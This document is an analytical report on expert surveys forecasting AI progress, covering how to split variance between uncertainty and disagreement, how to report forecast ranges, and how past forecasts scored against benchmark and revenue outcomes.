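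The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of LEAP's main date question, on AGI, gives only one range around 2050, from 2039 to 2065. By LEAP's usual convention, the ends of the range are the medians of the experts' own 25th and 75th percentile dates, so it describes a typical expert's uncertainty. It doesn't measure how much the experts disagree, because two panels could produce the same three dates even if one nearly agreed on 2050 and the other was split between 2035 and 2080.

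### Splitting the variation in two

The law of total variance separates individual uncertainty from disagreement. If expert *i*'s curve has a mean of *m*ᵢ and a standard deviation of *s*ᵢ, and *m* is the average of the *n* experts' means, the variance of the pooled distribution is

average of *s*ᵢ² + average of (*m*ᵢ − *m*)².

The left term measures the experts' own uncertainty, and the right term measures their disagreement. Suppose one expert's curve for the share of work hours has a mean of 20% and another's has a mean of 40%, both with a standard deviation of 10 points. The left term is 10², or 100. Each mean is 10 points from the average of 30%, so the right term is also 100. Uncertainty and disagreement therefore each account for half of the total variance.

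Across all the LEAP questions that let experts express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to the experts' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement among them. The split varies by question. Uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variation in forecasts of work hours in 2030 and 41% in forecasts of AI-discovered drugs in the same year.

The split between individual uncertainty and disagreement among experts can also change with the date. For work hours, the pooled standard deviation was 5.7 points for 2025 and 22 points for 2030, while the share of the variance due to individual uncertainty fell from 65% to 53%. Typical individual uncertainty rose from about 4.6 to 16 points, and disagreement rose proportionally more, from about 3.4 to 15 points.

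A 49/51 split also depends partly on who is on the panel. Adding economists who expect little from AI, or engineers who expect a great deal, would increase disagreement without making anyone less certain. The split doesn't measure accuracy either, since experts can be unsure and disagree with each other while all predicting dates that are too late.

### Why the split breaks down for dates

Variance squares each distance from the mean, so a few very late dates can dominate it.

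Suppose 100 experts all have the same lognormal forecast, with a median wait of 20 years and a standard deviation of 0.8 on the logarithmic scale. They don't disagree at all. The pooled standard deviation is 26 years, and individual uncertainty accounts for all of it. Now suppose that one expert changes her median to 1,000 years and the other 99 change nothing:

| | Before | One expert at 1,000 years | The same expert, less certain |
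|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement's share, in years | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Disagreement's share, in log years | 0% | 19% | 19% |
| Middle half of pooled distribution | 12–34 years | 12–35 years | 12–35 years |

One expert in a hundred raises disagreement's share of the variance from nothing to half. In the last column, her median is still 1,000 years, but her standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is 1.5 instead of 0.8. The extra variance in her own forecast reduces disagreement's share to 10%, even though the experts' medians are as far apart as before. The share therefore depends on the far tail of one person's curve, which an analyst usually has to extrapolate.

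Variance in years is misleading even without an outlier, because experts with late medians also have wide ranges in years. If each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts both have a standard deviation of 0.8 on the logarithmic scale, they contribute equally to the variance on that scale, but individual uncertainty would account for about 65% of the variance in years.

Analysts can instead apply the law of total variance to the logarithm of the waiting time. In the example, disagreement then accounts for the same 19% of the variance however unsure the late expert is. But this method cannot include answers of "never", and it magnifies differences between very short waits, so that one year and two years are as far apart as 20 and 40.

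Ranges based on quantiles avoid both problems. The middle half of the experts' medians stays meaningful as long as fewer than a quarter of them say "never", and the pooled interval barely changes in the example. Readers can compare quantile ranges directly, as with the 9–30% and 9–28% above, although unlike variance shares, they don't add up to 100%.

### ESPAI's narrow band and its divided experts

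ESPAI's charts of the combined forecast show a 95% bootstrap band around the average curve. How wide can it be? Probabilities lie between 0% and 100%, so when their average is 50%, their standard deviation cannot exceed 50 points. With 1,714 respondents, the band around the HLMI forecast in 2047 can therefore be no wider than about

1.96 × 50 / √1,714 ≈ 2.4 points

on either side. The curve rises by roughly one point a year at that stage, which gives the two or three years mentioned earlier.

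The respondents themselves are nowhere near as close together. In its reanalysis, which merges HLMI with the full automation of labor, AI Impacts replaces the bootstrap band with the central half of individual curves:

| Year | Median expert's probability | Central half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2048 | 20% | 1–60% |
| 2103 | 80% | 25–100% |

A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. AI Impacts chose a band containing the central half of the curves because the more usual 70% or 80% would have covered too much of the chart to be informative, and 95% would have filled almost all of it.

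Some of this spread comes from the survey's design. The merged answers cover two milestones and two question forms, which produce very different dates, so people with identical views might still give scattered answers. But respondents also disagreed widely when asked about one milestone in one form. Among people asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%.

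Researchers may not realize how divided they are. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% chose "a lot", while 46% chose "a moderate amount" and 44% "not much". The options are vague, but "not much" is a reasonable answer only for people in the middle of the range, not for those near either end.

Grace and colleagues explain in a caption that the bootstrap band became thinner between 2022 and 2023 because the sample was larger, and that the forecasts had not converged. The 25%-to-75% bars in the same paper are pooled intervals, so more respondents would not shorten them. The captions explain both kinds of range, but people often share charts without captions, and a reader could then mistake the thinner band for growing agreement.

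A range based on sampling error is still the right one for judging whether a difference between two editions could be due to chance. But the bootstrap resamples only the answers the survey received, so it cannot account for people who declined to take part or for the wording of the questions. Recruiting 100,000 researchers would have made the range very narrow, but it would not have changed the 17-year gap between the two question forms.

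### Writing the range down

A symmetrical "plus or minus" suits sampling error in a large survey, but not a skewed forecast. ESPAI's averaged curve for HLMI reached 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, so the early date is 16 years before the middle one and the late date is 63 years after it. Averaging those gaps gives "2047, plus or minus about 40 years", which would run from 2007, 16 years before the survey, to 2087, 23 years before the curve reached 80%.

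A factor describes this range better than a plus-or-minus number of years. Measured from 2023, the waits are 8, 24 and 87 years. The middle wait is 3 times the short one, and the long wait is 3.6 times the middle one, so "24 years, give or take a factor of about three" is a fair summary. Most readers will find calendar dates easier, though, and giving the dates at both ends of the range avoids the need for a single plus-or-minus figure.

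AI Impacts recommends reporting the range of answers from the middle half of experts as well as the 20% and 80% dates. If there is room for only one short sentence, AI Impacts would say that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103, without naming a median year. This stops people from quoting a single date, but readers could easily take "most likely" to mean "almost certainly", when the range holds 60% of the probability, with 20% on either side. The short version also leaves out the disagreement among experts.

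A fuller report of the 2023 HLMI forecast might read:

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,714 respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their averaged forecast gave a 20% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2047 and an 80% chance by 2110. The researchers disagreed widely. Among those asked for the chance of this happening within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%.

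This states the event, the method of combining the answers and the probability attached to each date, and it separates the forecast's uncertainty from the researchers' disagreement. A summary of LEAP's AGI forecast would also need to state the condition that the dates depend on: "The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the typical expert's middle date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065."

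## Which design choices have been checked against what happened?

Researchers have graded several sets of AI forecasts, but nobody seems to have compared question orders, rules for showing experts the group's forecast, or averaging methods on milestones that have since arrived. Averaging reduces individual experts' random errors but not a bias they all share, and the gradings help to tell the two apart. Graders also have to allow for timing, because they can grade milestones that arrive early before those that arrive late.

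### How to score a date forecast

Forecasts are easiest to score when the question names a year and asks for a probability. The Brier score is the squared penalty described earlier, averaged over many milestones. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

A date needs a different rule. If an expert names *q* as the year by which a milestone has probability *p* of having arrived, and it arrives in year *y*, her pinball loss is

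*p* · (*y* − *q*) if it arrives after *q*, or (1 − *p*) · (*q* − *y*) if it arrives before.

For a 50% date, the penalty is half the error in years. For a 90% date of 2040, the penalty is 9 points if the milestone arrives in 2050 but only 1 if it arrives in 2030, because milestones should rarely arrive after the date by which the expert was 90% sure they would.

Pinball loss requires an arrival date, and open milestones don't have one. Leaving them out biases the result. Suppose a group of experts gives 10 years as the 50% date for each of ten milestones, which then arrive after 3, 5, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13, 16, 24 and 40 years. Half come before the forecast date and half after, as they should. But a grader at the end of year 8 would have only four arrivals, all of them earlier than forecast, and might conclude that the experts were too cautious. A rival group that had said 6 years for everything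 would look much better:

| Score (lower is better) | Milestones | Forecast of 10 years | Forecast of 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball loss at year 8, arrivals only | 4 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Pinball loss at year 40 | 10 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Brier score for "by year 8" | 10 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The last row assumes the first group gave each milestone a 40% chance by year 8 and the rival group gave 60%. Its score ranks the groups correctly 32 years before the last milestone arrives, because it also counts the six milestones that haven't arrived yet. But it tests only the early part of each group's curve. In the 2023 ESPAI, the 80% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2110, so nobody can test the late end of that forecast for decades.

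### The 2016 milestones

Zhang and colleagues checked how many of the milestones in the 2016 ESPAI had arrived by January 2022. The forecasts implied about 3.9, and two had arrived. The forecasts in their own 2019 survey implied 1.65, and one had arrived. Neither difference was statistically significant, but this was an easy test to pass, since the 95% interval for the 2016 forecasts ran from one milestone to seven. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the 2016 respondents, because they had forecast when a leading lab could reach each milestone within a year if it tried, while the count included only milestones that someone had publicly reached.

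The two milestones that had arrived were AI beating top poker players, in July 2019, and beating people at Atari games, in March 2020. The combined 2016 forecasts had put their 50% dates in mid-2021 and late 2033. Overall, fewer milestones had arrived than the researchers expected. Beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds, for example, had a 50% date in 2020 but had still not happened in 2022. Grading only the two milestones that arrived would therefore make the researchers look too cautious.

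In a fuller grading, Levermore (2023) judged all 32 of the survey's narrow tasks as of February 2023. He used only the answers of people who had given years for fixed probabilities, because the earliest date put to the other half of the sample was still more than three years away. To allow for the definition of "feasible", he compared what labs had done after six and a half years with what respondents had expected to be feasible after five and a half. Respondents had expected about nine tasks to be feasible, and he judged that labs had done ten, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21.

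Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would become feasible, and gave each one a 31% chance, would have matched this score of 0.21. The respondents were right about how many tasks would become feasible, but there is only weak evidence that they knew which ones. Four of the eight tasks to which the median respondent gave at least a 50% chance had become feasible, compared with six of the other 24. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

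Levermore also tested whether different dates would have scored better. Multiplying every wait by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. He concluded that the original dates were about right. But his method rounds probabilities down, so a task partway between its 10% and 50% dates counts as 10%. Drawing straight lines between the dates in his table instead gives 0.22 for the original forecasts, 0.23 for the later ones and 0.25 for the earlier ones, so the original dates still score best, but only slightly.

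One disputed verdict can move the score by more than that. If a task had a forecast of 10%, switching its verdict from "no" to "yes" raises its penalty from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds 0.025 to the average of 32 tasks. An earlier version of the grading, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, gave 0.19, before Levermore changed his mind about two tasks after readers commented. Graders can also disagree. Zhang and colleagues counted the Atari milestone as reached in 2020, but Levermore still marked it as unmet in 2023.

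The poker and Atari results are weak evidence that asking for years produces more accurate forecasts. Among respondents who gave years, the median 50% dates were mid-2019 for poker and mid-2026 for Atari, both closer to the reported arrivals than the dates from Zhang and colleagues' combined curves. But asking for years usually produces earlier dates, which will look better on any milestone that arrives ahead of the combined forecast. Angry Birds, where the forecasts were too early, doesn't help to compare the question forms because the two dates were nearly the same.

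### The forecasts for 2025

One-year forecasts avoid much of the timing problem, because every question closes on the same day. In the survey that the website AI Digest ran for 2025, 421 people forecast benchmark scores and other measures of progress. They were mostly readers of its newsletter and followers on X, and few had long careers in AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the main results:

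| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
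| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

AI Futures Project, which helped analyze the survey, describes the benchmark forecasts as about right. That is true of RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but the SWE-bench forecast was 7 points too high, and the Cybench and OSWorld forecasts were 20 and 13 points too low. Epoch AI initially recorded an OSWorld score of 66.3%, which made that forecast look more accurate. Since the errors go in both directions, they don't suggest a general bias in the benchmark forecasts.

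The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. OpenAI raised three of those ratings, and the median forecasts for those increases had been 60%, 30% and 65%. The Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time.

The median revenue forecast missed by a factor of 1.9, and nearly all of that error must have been common to the group. If individuals typically missed by a factor of two, independently and equally often in each direction, the median of 400 forecasts would typically miss by only about 4%. The writer of the blog Planned Obsolescence, who took part, reports being somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

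Part of this shared error may have come from the questionnaire. It gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, a figure that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure shown, and the same multiple of the correct figure would have been about $22 billion, closing 40% of the gap between the median forecast and actual revenue. Epoch AI thinks an updated baseline would have helped less, because many participants seem to have assumed revenue would double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Averaging the forecasts could not have removed any error caused by the baseline, because all participants saw the same figure.

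More recent information probably helped participants forecast the benchmarks. About a third of the ranked participants answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which was much better at mathematics and coding than earlier models, but the published rankings imply that only eight of the top 41 did. The organizers also updated the reference scores shown in the survey after o3 came out. They did not assign participants to see the old or new scores, so the rankings can't separate the effect of the new scores from that of the news.

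Participants who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it sooner, so the 2025 results give little reason to prefer either group's date. They also give little support to the naive reading, suggested by AI Futures Project, that accurate benchmark forecasts put AI on track for HLMI in 2030, the participants' median date.

### LEAP's forecasts of record scores

In several of LEAP's short-range questions, respondents forecast the highest score that any AI system will have reached by a given date. Because a record score can't fall, a forecast can prove too low years before the deadline but can't prove too high until the deadline passes. Any errors reported before then will therefore be forecasts that were too low, even if just as many eventually prove too high.

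In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. The 2026 forecast was certainly too low. According to a note under the article, however, the score came from solving five of only 15 problems, so a couple of lucky solutions would make a large difference. Earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

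A later question was about the 80% time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In spring 2026 the longest was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on May 8, before the survey closed, the research organization METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public's median was already too low, and the experts' median would be too low if the record rose by more than about 10% in the rest of the year. That seems likely because the record had just doubled, but nobody can score the forecast until the year ends. Some panelists may also have seen METR's result before they answered.

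Graders can reach opposite verdicts on the same horizon data if they use different versions of a forecast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace forecast by the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in its original published graph, which contained an error.

For FrontierMath, Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert in 2025 expected a best score of 75% by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. About 23% of the experts had a median forecast of at least 90%. By the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%, more than half the experts' figure with five years to go. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that when the best single run stood at 29%, models had already solved 57% of the problems at least once, so further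 gains could already be expected.

Later scores are not strictly comparable with that forecast because Epoch AI revised the benchmark in June 2026. It corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3, which LEAP used to define saturation, and removed five more, according to its page on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. LEAP's organizers will need to decide which version counts.

### Errors that averaging cannot remove

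The clearest evidence of shared bias comes from the 2022 persuasion tournament. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual. This tests combined forecasts against actual outcomes, including on AI questions, but it compares the median only with individuals, not with other ways of averaging.

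Combining forecasts did not make the group accurate on four AI questions, three about benchmarks and one about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Adding more people with similar beliefs would have made these figures more stable but no closer to the truth. Having people answer before seeing others' forecasts would not have helped either, because people can make the same mistake independently.

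Timing explains some of this result, since AI winning gold early made the Olympiad question resolve early. Timing is a weaker explanation for the three benchmark misses, because those questions were about near-future scores.

Experts sometimes expect technology too soon, so analysts can't correct forecasts simply by moving every date earlier. The same tournament's participants were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to capture hundreds of thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was about 10,000. Earlier dates would also have scored worse on the 2016 narrow tasks, so that result doesn't support moving all AI dates earlier. Accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions was unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk, so the best short-range forecasters don't offer an obvious correction for distant dates.

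A shared bias can also distort a comparison of averaging methods. In the earlier example, three experts' probabilities had a mean of 22% and a median of 5%. If the milestone arrives in time, the mean has a squared penalty of 0.60 and the median 0.90. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.05 and 0.0025. When AI advances faster than most experts expected, the mean will therefore tend to score better because it gives more weight to the optimists, even if the median would do better in other periods.

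Zhang and colleagues called in 2022 for research into which way of asking experts produces the most accurate forecasts. Researchers could start with the 2016 narrow tasks, whose ten-year deadlines have passed, and use them to score both forms of the question and several averaging methods. They could not test question order or the effect of showing respondents the group's forecast this way, because the survey would have had to assign those conditions at random.
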